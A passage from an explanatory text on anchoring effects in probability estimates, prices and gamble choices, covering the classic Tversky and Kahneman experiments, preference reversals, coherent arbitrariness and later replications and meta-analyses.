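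Suppose a flood would cost a homeowner $100,000, the yearly risk is a constant 1%, and insurance costs $900 a year. The policy is worth buying every year because the expected loss is $1,000. But an owner who estimates the risk at 0.5% when floods are out of mind and 2% after one has happened will buy insurance only after a flood, then drop it as the memory fades.

One way to counter this is to describe the risk over a longer period. A flood with a 1% chance each year has a 22% chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of happening at least once in 25 years. Kunreuther and Slovic report that lengthening the period made disasters seem more probable to laboratory participants. They doubted that information alone would persuade enough homeowners to buy insurance, and suggested that banks might have to require it for a mortgage.

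## Anchoring in numerical estimates

A flood risk stated over 25 years gives a homeowner a larger number to think about than the same risk stated per year. Even a number that carries no information can pull a later estimate toward it. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to produce a number between 0 and 100, then asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number. Participants then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25% in a group that started from 10 and 45% in a group that started from 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

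Under Bayes' rule, the number on the wheel should not have affected the estimates. The wheel is as likely to stop at 10 if African countries make up a quarter of the United Nations as if they make up half, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An investigator can see the error without knowing the correct percentage, because two similar groups should give similar answers even if they see different numbers on the wheel.

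People can also supply the starting number themselves. Tversky and Kahneman gave two groups of high-school students five seconds to estimate a product written on a blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and gave a median estimate of 2,250. The other saw the same numbers in ascending order and gave a median of 512. The correct answer is 40,320.

In five seconds, most people can do only the first few multiplications and must guess the rest. Someone who multiplies four numbers reaches 1,680 in the descending order (8 × 7 × 6 × 5) but only 24 in the ascending order (1 × 2 × 3 × 4). If people then adjust upward too little, both groups will answer too low, and the ascending group will be lower still. The difference between the groups is better evidence for anchoring than the low answers themselves, since people might underestimate large products for other reasons. But nobody recorded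 how far the students got, so we can only guess their starting numbers.

### The anchoring index

Researchers often express the strength of the effect as an anchoring index:

index = (median estimate with high anchor − median estimate with low anchor) ÷ (high anchor − low anchor)

The index is 0 if people ignore the anchor and 1 if their estimates move as far as the anchor does. For the wheel of fortune, it is

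(45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 0.36

so an anchor 10 points higher raised the median estimate by about 3.6 points.

The index depends partly on which anchors the investigator chooses, because a very extreme anchor makes the denominator large and estimates seldom shift by as much. In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995) dealt with this by first asking a separate group for estimates without an anchor. They then used the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors for the other participants. This makes the index comparable across questions about rivers, populations and speeds.

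With this method, about 15% of people should think the true value is above the high anchor, since that share of the first group gave higher estimates. Jacowitz and Kahneman found that a bias like anchoring also affected people's comparisons with the anchor. The anchor therefore seems to affect people before they begin their own estimate.

### Bets on compound events

Anchoring may explain a pattern in bets that Maya Bar-Hillel reported in *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973). Participants chose between bets on draws from bags of marbles, with each marble going back into the bag before the next draw. Three of the possible bets were:

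- drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, with a probability of 0.9⁷ = 0.48
- drawing a red marble once from a bag that is half red, with a probability of 0.50
- drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag that is 10% red, with a probability of 1 − 0.9⁷ = 0.52

Most participants preferred betting on seven reds in a row to betting on a single draw, and preferred the single draw to betting on at least one red in seven tries. Both times they chose the less likely event. With a $10 prize, each mistake would lower their expected winnings by about $0.22.

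Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that people start from the probability of a single step and adjust it too little. A person who starts from 0.9 might come down only to 0.6, and one who starts from 0.1 might go up only to 0.4. Both would make the choices that Bar-Hillel observed. These beliefs are incoherent for anyone who accepts what the bags contain and that the draws are independent, because those two facts fix the compound probabilities. But they need not involve the conjunction fallacy, since 0.6 is still below 0.9.

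The bets are good evidence that people judge the probability of a compound event to be too close to the probability of a single step. They are weaker evidence that people start from the single-step probability and adjust it, because someone who made no adjustment and just found a 90% chance at each draw attractive would choose the same way.

Tversky and Kahneman applied the same reasoning to plans, which usually succeed only if every stage does. Suppose a new product must pass ten independent stages, each with a 95% chance of success. The chance of passing all ten is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If development costs £7 million and success brings in £10 million, the expected loss is about £1 million. A manager who starts from 95% and adjusts down only to 80% expects a gain of £1 million and goes ahead.

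Anchoring can lead people to underestimate the chance that a complex system will fail. A machine with 100 essential parts, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, has a 63% chance of breaking down that year (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A person who starts from 1% is likely to guess much less than 63%. Tversky and Kahneman gave a nuclear reactor and the human body as examples of such systems.

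Outside the laboratory, however, stages and parts are seldom independent. A good team that does well at the first stage of a project will probably do well at the next, so the chance of overall success is higher than the product of the separate stages' probabilities. A manager who says 80% may have this in mind. This makes it harder to prove that a particular plan is too optimistic than that someone has misjudged the odds of drawing marbles from a bag.

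### Ranges that are too narrow

Decision analysts often ask experts for a range instead of a single estimate. An expert might name one value that a stock index has only a 1% chance of falling below, and another that it has a 1% chance of exceeding. Over many such questions, about 2% of the true values should fall outside these ranges. Tversky and Kahneman reported that in most studies about 30% did. Experienced judges made the same error, and it persisted when scoring rules rewarded well-calibrated answers.

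Such errors can be expensive. Suppose a builder faces a £100,000 penalty for finishing after a certain date and thinks there is a 1% chance of doing so. The builder calculates an expected penalty of £1,000 and accepts the clause for an extra £5,000. If the 30% of misses fall equally on both sides of people's ranges, a builder who chooses dates this way will finish late 15% of the time. The expected penalty is then £15,000, and the builder loses £10,000 on average.

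Tversky and Kahneman attributed the narrow ranges at least partly to anchoring. In their account, people set each end of a range by starting from their best estimate and moving too little up or down from it. If so, the error should change when the question provides a different starting point.

In an experiment on 24 quantities, one group set values at odds of 9 to 1, but a second group gave those same values odds of only 3 to 1. The first group was too confident, since events to which it gave a 10% chance happened 24% of the time. The second group was not confident enough, giving an average probability of 34% to events that happened 26% of the time. A general tendency to overrate one's own knowledge would not explain why the two groups erred in opposite directions when judging the same values.

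### Four explanations

Psychologists agree that anchoring occurs but still disagree about why. The table lists four explanations, each with a prediction that helps distinguish it from the others.

| Explanation | How the anchor affects the estimate | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient adjustment | People start at the anchor and move away from it, but stop too soon | With less time, estimates stay closer to the anchor |
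| Selective recall | People consider whether the anchor could be correct, and this brings to mind evidence that fits it | Examples that come to mind match the anchor |
| Scale distortion | The anchor makes other numbers on the same scale seem larger or smaller | Considering another number on the scale removes the effect |
| The anchor as a hint | People assume the questioner chose the number for a reason | A number that people know to be random has no effect |

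Tversky and Kahneman originally attributed anchoring to insufficient adjustment from a starting value. Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich later described the process in more detail. A person asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from 0°C, decide that this is too warm, move down a little and check again. Because the person stops at the first temperature that seems plausible, the estimate will usually fall at the warm end of the plausible range and be too high.

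If people move steadily away from the anchor, interrupting them should leave them closer to it. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti et al., 2025) reports four preregistered studies that tested this with 898 participants in total. In one, 180 people estimated river lengths after seeing a number that was either half or twice the true length. High anchors raised estimates by an average of 1,629 km for people with a two-minute limit and 1,507 km for people with no limit, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In another, 368 people answered general-knowledge questions. Those with a seven-second limit took 4 seconds on average and the others took 10, but the anchors affected both groups about equally.

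The other two studies are less informative because the anchoring effect disappeared. When participants marked distances between cities on a line, they adjusted away from the anchor and past the true value. When they chose between two possible answers, the anchor made no significant difference. Across all four studies, the correlation between time pressure and the strength of anchoring was 0.02.

Röseler and colleagues concluded that people do not adjust in only one direction, and suggested that they may move back and forth. That would explain the results, but a model with backward steps no longer implies that less time means more anchoring, so it needs a new prediction. Time pressure might also make people adjust faster instead of stopping sooner. Falk Lieder and colleagues see early stopping as an efficient use of limited thinking time. In their experiment, people did rely more on a starting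 number when time was costly, but Röseler and colleagues doubt that the task was similar enough to ordinary anchoring to count as evidence.

Other evidence on adjustment is mixed. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* lists two attempts to replicate Epley and Gilovich's work on why people stop adjusting too soon; one failed and the other had mixed results. But *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment with 1,968 people, found stronger anchoring when a second task occupied participants' attention, as one would expect if adjustment takes effort. The simple one-way version of the theory looks wrong, but some form of adjustment may still be right.

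**Selective recall.** Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed that people answer the first question by considering whether the anchor might be the true value. A person asked whether the Eiffel Tower is taller or shorter than 800 metres thinks of reasons it might be that tall, and still has them in mind when making an estimate. The theory fits Mussweiler's finding that an anchor can influence estimates a week later. *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect* (Bahník and Strack, 2016) also supports it. Bahník and Strack argued that the anchor should have no extra effect if it brings to mind only what the final question would bring to mind anyway.

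More direct tests have not supported the theory. Harris and colleagues (2019) ran four experiments testing for what they considered a signature of selective recall, and a fifth using a different method, but found no evidence for it in any of them. They also cautioned that some of the earlier tests had a shaky theoretical basis, which weakens the earlier successes and also makes the failures less decisive. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* (Bahník, 2021) reports a simpler test in which people compared something with an anchor and then named an example of the same category. If the anchor had selectively brought matching evidence to mind, their examples should have been closer to it, but they were not.

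In their scale distortion theory, Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor changes what numbers mean to people but not their impression of the object. After someone has thought about 800 metres, 300 metres seems short, so they choose a larger number to express the same impression of a tower's height. The distortion should be brief, because the next number they consider will distort the scale again.

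*Anchoring without scale distortion* (Bahník, 2021) tested this with 512 participants in Prague. A simulated slot machine produced a random number from 1 to 1,000, and participants said whether an object was larger or smaller than that many metres. They did this for 13 objects, including the Eiffel Tower and Angel Falls, and then estimated the size of each. Twelve other questions in metres therefore came between each anchor and its estimate. Moving the anchor from 1 to 1,000 still raised the estimate by about 234 metres, an index of 0.23. The anchor for the previous object had no clear effect, although it should have mattered more if the distortion came from recent numbers.

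The result makes scale distortion an unlikely explanation for most anchoring, but it does not rule out that people recalled each anchor when they made the estimate.

A person who treats an anchor as evidence may be weighting it rationally. If a stranger asks whether a river is longer or shorter than 5,000 km, it is reasonable to suppose that its length is somewhere near 5,000 km. Participants in the general-knowledge study by Röseler and colleagues had even better reason to treat the anchor as evidence, because the instructions presented it as another participant's answer.

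Bahník's experiment was designed to rule this out. Participants knew the range of possible anchors and watched the slot machine produce each one. They could not check that the machine was random, and some may have suspected a trick. Andrew Gelman, a statistician, has repeated the wheel study in class with slips of paper stating that a computer chose the number at random. He generally found an effect, according to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*. Suspicion seems unlikely to account for all of these results, but anchoring is probably stronger when the number's origin is unclear and people can take it as a hint.

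### Fifty years of experiments

The largest review of the evidence, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, combined 2,601 effect sizes, of which 1,280 compared a high anchor with a low one. On average, people given the high anchor made estimates about 0.8 standard deviations higher than people given the low anchor (g = 0.825). If the estimates are normally distributed, a random person from the high group would give a larger number than a random person from the low group about 72% of the time. The effect remained large after corrections for what the review describes as extensive publication bias.

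Effect sizes varied widely around that average, and about 94% of the variation was due to something other than sampling error. The effect was weaker or absent when the anchor was a random number or came from a different kind of quantity, and when participants merely happened to see it or had incentives to be accurate.

Openly random numbers are the best test of whether irrelevant numbers move judgment, because participants have no good reason to use them. Their weaker effect suggests that part of the average effect comes from people treating anchors as hints. The preregistered metastudy also found less anchoring when the anchor was less informative, and *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of prices, found larger effects for non-random anchors. The figure of 0.825 therefore overstates how far people depart from rational weighting, even if it correctly describes how far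 their estimates move.

The evidence is weakest for incidental anchors, which are numbers that people see without comparing them to anything, such as the number on an athlete's shirt. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* reports that 73% of published tests found an effect. But it estimates that only about 6% of all tests run, including unpublished ones, would have reached significance, compared with about 5% by chance alone. David Shanks and colleagues reached the same negative conclusion in 2020 with a meta-analysis and new experiments. There is little reason to think numbers influence people just by being nearby. In the experiments that reliably produce anchoring, people have to consider the anchor as a possible answer.

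The finding about incentives is less secure. It rests on a comparison between studies that paid for accuracy and studies that did not, and these may have differed in other ways. *50 Years of Anchoring*, an earlier version of the review, also reported the experiment with 1,968 people, which did not find that incentives reduced anchoring. This agrees with Tversky and Kahneman's original result. In experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, a $50 prize for the most accurate participant and a warning about the direction of the bias did not remove it. Experiments that vary only the incentive are a better guide to its effect, so payment probably helps little, perhaps because people who want to be accurate still do not know how far the anchor has moved their estimates.

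People who are especially prone to anchoring are hard to identify. In *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024) analysed 41 studies in which 9,825 people answered several anchoring questions. The average correlation between susceptibility on one question and on another was only 0.13. Someone who stays close to the anchor when estimating the length of a river may therefore ignore it when estimating the speed of a cat. This makes it difficult to test theories that attribute anchoring to stable traits, such as how readily a person stops adjusting.

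### When the estimate moves but the choice does not

If an anchor changes a person's subjective probability, it should sometimes change what the person does. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 191 family physicians in Iowa, who read about a woman who might have a blood clot in the lung. One group first said whether the chance of a clot was more or less than 1%, and the other whether it was more or less than 90%. Both groups then estimated the chance and chose what to do. The average estimate was 23% after the low anchor and 53% after the high one, but the two groups chose equally aggressive treatment.

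Anchors also shifted the estimates of HIV-positive patients in New York who judged the risk to a partner after a condom broke. Their estimates averaged 43% after an anchor of 1% and 64% after an anchor of 90%, but the anchors did not significantly affect the remedies the patients recommended.

Expected utility theory offers one explanation. A doctor should order a scan whenever the chance of a clot is above a threshold that depends on the cost of the scan and the danger of missing a clot. If the threshold is 5%, doctors who estimate the chance at 23% and at 53% should both order the scan. Most of the physicians did choose a test as their strongest measure. But this cannot be the full explanation, because physicians who gave higher estimates tended to choose more aggressive treatment. Some of them must have been near a threshold, and the anchor should have moved them across it.

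The anchors may instead have changed the numbers that people reported without changing how worried they were, an effect called scale distortion. A doctor who says 30% after considering 1% would then be more worried than one who says 30% after considering 90%. Brewer and colleagues' data fit this explanation. Among physicians who gave similar estimates, those with the *low* anchor chose more aggressive treatment, and the patients showed the same pattern. Bahník's experiment does not rule out scale distortion here, because the physicians gave their estimates immediately after the anchor. But both of Brewer and colleagues' experiments used imaginary cases and only a few levels of treatment, so they could have missed a small effect on choices.

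A shift in the reported number matters more when someone has to name a price, because the number is then the choice itself.

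## Anchoring in prices and in choices between gambles

Someone who overestimates the share of African countries in the United Nations can look up the figure, but no correct figure exists for the lowest price at which a person would sell a gamble. A seller who knows the gamble's probabilities exactly must still decide how much the chance to play is worth. If an anchor moves this seller's price, it has changed that value, or at least the value the seller reports, without changing any belief, so better information about the probabilities would not remove the effect.

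### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Before Tversky and Kahneman had described anchoring, Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, found that people's prices for gambles could contradict their choices. One of their pairs was:

- the P bet, with a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- the $ bet, with a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

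The two bets have almost equal expected values, $3.95 and $3.94. Participants chose which bet in each pair they would rather play, and later priced each bet separately. In two of the experiments, this price was the lowest they would accept to sell the bet. By procedure invariance, the bet a person chooses should also have the higher selling price. Many participants instead chose the P bet and put a higher price on the $ bet, a pattern now called preference reversal.

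| Experiment | Participants | Chose the P bet but priced the $ bet higher (% of P choices) | Chose the $ bet but priced the P bet higher (% of $ choices) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling prices, imaginary bets | 173 | 83 | 6 |
| Buying prices, imaginary bets | 66 | 51 | 27 |
| Selling prices, real bets | 14 | 56 | 11 |

Random mistakes alone could not make the rates in the table so lopsided if people had the same underlying preferences in both tasks. The participants were not indifferent between the bets either. In the first experiment, they rated how strongly they preferred the bet they had chosen, and the ratings were just as high when their prices later contradicted the choice.

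The experiment with real bets gave participants several chances to be consistent. They made each choice and set each price three times, with a reminder of their earlier answers before the third. A roulette wheel then produced a random offer for each bet. If the offer was at least as high as the participant's price, the participant sold the bet for the amount of the offer, and otherwise played it. Under this rule, participants do best to state exactly what the bet is worth to them, because a higher price could make them miss a good offer and a lower one could make them sell for too little.

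Lichtenstein and Slovic then tried to talk 11 of the participants out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, and three changed only after the experimenter explained how to exploit them. For example, a participant might price the $ bet at $7.50 and the P bet at $3.90 but prefer to play the P bet. The experimenter could sell them the $ bet for $7.50, exchange it for the P bet, and buy the P bet back for $3.90. The participant would have lost $3.60 and own neither bet, and the experimenter could start again. The last two participants still insisted that their answers reflected how they felt. They could have avoided this loss by refusing to buy at their own selling price, since people usually ask more for a bet than they would pay for it, but their prices would still have disagreed with their choices.

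### Starting from the prize

Lichtenstein and Slovic proposed that people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downward for the odds and the possible loss, but that they adjust too little. When people choose between two bets, they can compare the odds and the prizes directly, so there is no obvious starting number.

To price the bets at their expected value, a person has to come down only five cents for the P bet, from $4 to $3.95, but more than $12 for the $ bet, from $16 to $3.94. If people make 70% of the necessary adjustment, they will price the P bet at about $3.97 and the $ bet at about $7.56. Participants in the first experiment showed a similar pattern, on average pricing $ bets $3.56 above their expected value and P bets seven cents below it.

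The experiment with buying prices used 49 pairs of bets, enough to compare what influenced prices with what influenced choices. The larger the prize in the $ bet relative to the prize in the P bet, the more often people priced the $ bet higher (a correlation of 0.55). But the relative size of the prizes had no effect on which bet they chose (−0.03). The possible losses strongly affected choices but had no effect on which bet people priced higher. In the experiment with real bets, one participant set a price just under half the prize on a bet with 7 chances in 36 of winning. When the experimenter pointed this out, the participant said he had considered the odds when choosing but not when pricing.

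### Inconsistent prices or circular choices

A preference reversal may occur because people misprice the gambles or because their choices are intransitive, meaning that they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. In 1990, Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman separated the two explanations by adding, as a third option, a sure sum of money that lay between the person's two prices.

Suppose the participant who priced the $ bet at $7.50 and the P bet at $3.90 but chose the P bet is now offered a choice between each bet and $5 in cash. If the prices are right, this person will take the $ bet over the cash and the cash over the P bet. Together with the original choice of the P bet over the $ bet, those choices are intransitive. If the person takes the cash over the $ bet, however, the $7.50 price was too high by the person's own choices, which is a failure of procedure invariance. Taking the P bet over the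 cash would likewise show that the $3.90 price was too low.

Only about 10% of the reversals that Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman analysed involved circular choices. In nearly two thirds, the person had overpriced the $ bet and priced the P bet consistently. In most of the rest, the person had overpriced the $ bet and underpriced the P bet, and in a few they had only underpriced the P bet. Economists had pointed out that a random offer encourages honest pricing only if people already obey certain axioms of expected utility theory. The researchers avoided this problem by making no random offers. Instead, they told participants that they would play either the bet they had chosen from a pair or the bet they had priced higher.

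The anchoring account predicts the overpricing of the $ bet, but Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman preferred a broader explanation called scale compatibility. On this view, people give more weight to a feature of an option when it is in the same units as their answer. A dollar prize therefore counts for more when they answer in dollars, whether or not they start from the prize and adjust. Slovic, Dale Griffin and Tversky supported this view when they found fewer reversals with prizes such as a dinner for two than with money. Anchoring on the prize is one way that compatibility could work, but the broader account is safer because the experiments on time pressure produced little evidence that people adjust steadily away from an anchor.

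### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that weak incentives or poor procedures had produced the reversals. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they describe their experiments as "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". One group of students received a flat fee and another played the bets for real money. Among the flat-fee students, 56% of P choices led to a reversal, compared with 70% among those playing for real money.

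Real money made almost no difference to how often students reversed their preferences. Reversals made up about 27% of all pairs without incentives and 25% with them. The reversal rate among P-bet choices was higher with incentives, but students playing for real money also chose the P bet less often, in 36% of pairs instead of 48%. The higher rate is therefore not evidence that money made them less consistent. The small effect of incentives was still a serious result for economists who had expected them to remove reversals.

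Lichtenstein and Slovic also tested their bets in a Las Vegas casino, with gamblers as participants. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* reports reversals there for bets with positive and with negative expected value. Neither inexperience with gambling nor the artificial setting of a laboratory can therefore fully explain the reversals.

Repeated trading reduced preference reversals more than payment alone did. Collins and James (2015) note that reversals persisted despite Grether and Plott's changes of method, but that James Cox and Grether reduced them in 1996. In Cox and Grether's auctions, participants adjusted their bids after seeing the market price. They may have learned what the bets were worth to them, or they may only have moved toward a new number. An experiment with social-security digits lends some support to the second possibility.

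### Social-security numbers and the price of a keyboard

The prize in a gamble is relevant to its value, but Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, in *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), tested whether an irrelevant number could also affect what people would pay. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories, with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social-security number into a price in dollars and said whether they would buy each product at that price. They then stated their willingness to pay, the highest price they would give for each product. The answers were binding, and a chance device decided whether a student actually bought a product and which of the two answers determined the sale.

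The table gives the average willingness to pay for four of the products.

| Last two digits of social-security number | Cordless trackball | Cordless keyboard | Average wine | Rare wine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth of students | $8.64 | $16.09 | $8.64 | $11.73 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $14.45 | $22.45 |
| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $12.55 | $18.09 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $15.45 | $24.55 |
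| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $27.91 | $37.55 |

Students with the highest digits would pay more than three times as much for the keyboard as students with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Ariely and colleagues called this pattern "coherent arbitrariness" because the general level of a person's prices is arbitrary but the prices are consistent with one another.

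They propose that people begin with only a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anywhere from $5 to $30 for the average wine. If the person is first asked about $25, they have to decide somehow, and they then treat that decision as a precedent. If they agreed to pay $25 for the average wine, they would have to offer more for the rare one.

A product's market price complicates the test. Nobody should pay $50 for a keyboard that a nearby shop sells for $30, so someone who takes the anchor as a clue to the shop price can reasonably change their offer. Ariely and colleagues therefore ran further experiments with an unpleasant noise, which has no shop price. Participants heard a sample, said whether they would listen again for a certain payment, and then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of various lengths. Those first asked about 50 cents wanted an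 average of 60 cents, while those first asked about 10 cents wanted 40. The gap did not close over nine rounds, although everyone knew what the noise was like. Both groups asked for more to listen for longer.

In another experiment, the length of the first noise affected prices as much as the anchor did. Some participants priced noises of 100, 300 and 600 seconds in that order, and others priced them in reverse. Their first prices were fairly close, at $3.78 for the shortest noise and $5.16 for the longest. The first group then raised its prices as the noises got longer, and the second lowered its prices as they got shorter. As a result, people who started with the shortest noise asked for $5.56 for the 300-second one, while those who started with the longest asked for $3.65.

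Trading did not remove the effect of the anchors. When small groups bid against one another for the chance to earn money by listening, bids within each group became more alike, but the bids of high-anchor and low-anchor groups did not converge. People in a market can therefore come to agree on a price without moving closer to any value they held beforehand.

The anchor did not seem to change how unpleasant participants found the noise. When they ranked it among annoyances such as missing a bus, the ranking did not depend on their social-security number. This resembles the doctors whose estimates of the chance of a blood clot changed while their treatment did not. In the last experiment, the anchor also affected a choice that did not involve money, between the noise and a drink of vinegar mixed with Gatorade. Participants whose first question mentioned one minute of noise would accept up to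 82 seconds of it on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those whose first question mentioned three minutes.

### Why arbitrary prices look like ordinary demand

A demand curve shows how many people would buy a product at each price. If five buyers valued the average wine at the five averages in the table, four would buy it at $10, two at $15 and one at $20. Demand falls as the price rises, as economic theory predicts, even though social-security digits helped determine who buys.

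We can't infer where the valuations came from by looking at the slope of the demand curve, because once each person has a maximum price, raising the price can only reduce the number of buyers. Ariely and colleagues cite the economist Gary Becker, who pointed out in 1962 that even consumers who chose at random from what they could afford would produce downward-sloping demand.

An economist who followed one buyer might not find a contradiction, because a person who remembers their earlier answers and stays consistent with them can have transitive preferences. The arbitrariness appears only when similar people see different anchors. This arbitrariness matters because economists often treat a purchase as evidence that the buyer is better off. If a buyer pays $40 for a keyboard after considering $90, but would have refused to pay more than $20 after considering $10, the purchase is poor evidence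 of that.

### Attempts to repeat the result

Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects, and some have found none. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis repeated the shopping experiment with 78 people, using computer-generated random numbers instead of social-security digits. The anchor had no significant effect on any of the six products. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the noise experiment with 116 people. Participants with the high anchor asked for more, but the effect was much smaller than in the original and not statistically significant. As in the original, the experimenter named fixed sums as anchors, so the weaker result cannot be due to the anchors being more obviously random.

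A preregistered experiment in Amsterdam made it more obvious that the anchor was random. Each of 316 students rolled a ten-sided die twice to produce a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that price, and then named the lowest price they would accept. The averages were €6.07 for students with high anchors and €5.79 for those with low ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Students with anchors in the highest fifth asked for 1.07 times as much on average as those in the lowest fifth, whereas the ratios in the original shopping experiment ran from about 2.2 to 3.5. With so many participants, the study would almost certainly have detected even a moderate effect.

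Social-security digits are less obviously meaningless than the roll of a die. When Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson used them as anchors in 1999, 34% of participants in one experiment and 15% in another said they had thought the digits were informative. If such beliefs cause the anchoring effect, anchored prices arise more because people mistake the anchor for evidence than because they have no settled idea of what the goods are worth to them.

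The experiments in Yoon, Fong and Dimoka (2019), *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments*, are hard to reconcile with that conclusion. They tested whether differences in procedure explained the conflicting results. In the first experiment, 116 students, some in class and others in a laboratory, used either their social-security digits or a number drawn from a deck of 100 cards as an anchor. Each additional dollar in the anchor raised willingness to pay by about 19 cents, and neither the source of the number nor the setting made a significant difference. In a second experiment, it made no difference whether students thought they were in a class exercise or a research study.

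In a third experiment, participants drew a new number for each product, and some first recalled what they had paid for similar things. The anchors still had an effect. This is weaker evidence about random numbers than it seems, because each product had its own deck, with numbers chosen to suit its likely price. A high card for the vacuum cleaner could have been a clue that vacuum cleaners were expensive. The first experiment avoids this problem because it used the same deck for every product and the students drew before seeing any of the products. But the students may not have known that the numbers were unrelated to the prices, and the groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between cards and digits.

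Yoon and colleagues then combined their results with those of three earlier shopping experiments and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and willingness to pay. The effect was stronger when the anchors covered the range of prices people might plausibly pay. In the first experiment, 67% of valuations of a keyboard fell between $25 and $75, but only 8% of valuations of a box of chocolates did. Moving the anchor from $25 to $75 was therefore unlikely to change anyone's offer for the chocolates. Fudenberg and colleagues' anchors covered less of the plausible range than those in the other studies, but this explains only a small part of the difference in results.

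*Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies, reports the same average correlation of 0.27. The correlation was 0.21 for random anchors, 0.28 for fixed numbers given without explanation, and 0.42 for numbers with some relevance to the product, such as another person's price. A correlation of 0.21 means that the anchor accounts for about 4% of the variation in people's prices. Even this may be too high for numbers that people know to be meaningless, because the random category includes social-security digits. Later publications reported steadily smaller effects. Few small studies reported weak results, a possible sign of publication bias, although a statistical test did not confirm it. Financial incentives had no clear effect once the analysis allowed for other differences between the studies.

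Numbers that look like possible prices move people's valuations by a moderate amount, and part of that movement may be a reasonable response to a hint about value. Transparently random numbers have at most a small effect, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that any stray number can double or triple what people will pay. The finding that people price goods consistently relative to one another, even when the general level shifts, has held up better, though it matters less if the shifts are small. Preference reversal doesn't depend on these results, because its anchor is the gamble's own prize, which is clearly relevant to what the gamble is worth.

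### Starting values and the measurement of utility

Decision analysts need a person's utilities before they can recommend a choice, and they usually obtain them by asking about simple gambles. An analyst can set the utility of nothing at 0 and the utility of £100 at 1, then ask what sure sum is as good as a 50% chance of £100. If the answer is £40, then £40 has a utility of 0.5. The analyst can also ask what chance of £100 is as good as a certain £40. The answer should be 50%, because both questions concern the same point on the person's utility curve.

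John Hershey and Paul Schoemaker tested this in 1985 by asking people one type of question and later using their answers to set up the other type. Many people did not return to the probability they had started with. Studies of the two methods have generally found that people seem more cautious about gains when they state a probability than when they state a sum of money. Hershey and Schoemaker suggested that when the sure sum is fixed, people treat it as already theirs and see the gamble as a risk of losing it. This differs from adjusting too little from a number, but it also makes the measured utility depend on which value the analyst supplies.

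In 1989, Johnson and David Schkade found a more direct effect of anchoring. They asked people whether a gamble was worth more or less to them than a given sum, and then asked exactly how much it was worth. Higher starting sums led to higher answers. Anchors had a similar effect when people stated a probability instead of a sum.

Such a shift can reverse the analyst's advice. Suppose a client says that a 50% chance of £100 is worth £35 after starting from a low figure, but would have said £45 after starting from a high one. The analyst fits the curve u(x) = (x/100)ᵃ to the answer, which gives a = 0.66 for £35 and a = 0.87 for £45. The client must now choose between £75 for certain and an 80% chance of £100. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.80 on either curve, while the utility of £75 is 0.83 on the first curve and 0.78 on the second. The analyst would therefore recommend the sure £75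 after the low figure and the gamble after the high one, although the client's beliefs are the same in both cases.

The first figure mentioned can also affect answers in surveys that put a money value on health. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, asked Spanish respondents whether they would give up part of their monthly consumption to live in perfect health. The first question mentioned a cut of 12.5%, 25% or 50%, and after a follow-up question respondents stated the largest cut they would accept. Raising the first figure by 10 percentage points raised the stated maximum by about three to four points. The choices were hypothetical, and respondents might have taken the first figure as a hint about what was reasonable. Burone and Leitner wanted to use the answers to compare people's well-being, by subtracting what each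 person would give up for perfect health from what they consume. Changing the first figure reversed few of these comparisons overall, but it reversed a noticeable share of those between people with similar consumption.

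## Experiments that compare the heuristics with rational weighting

An anchor can move an answer without being evidence at all. Most decisions also involve real evidence and a base rate, and a person can give either of them the wrong weight. The economist David Grether, who with Charles Plott had tried to remove preference reversals, found a way to measure the two weights separately. He wrote Bayes' rule in logarithms, which turns the multiplication of odds into addition, and let each term have its own weight:

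log posterior odds = c × log likelihood ratio + d × log prior odds

Under Bayes' rule, c and d both equal 1. A person underweights the evidence if c is below 1 and the base rate if d is below 1. Someone who judges purely by resemblance ignores the base rate, so their d is 0.

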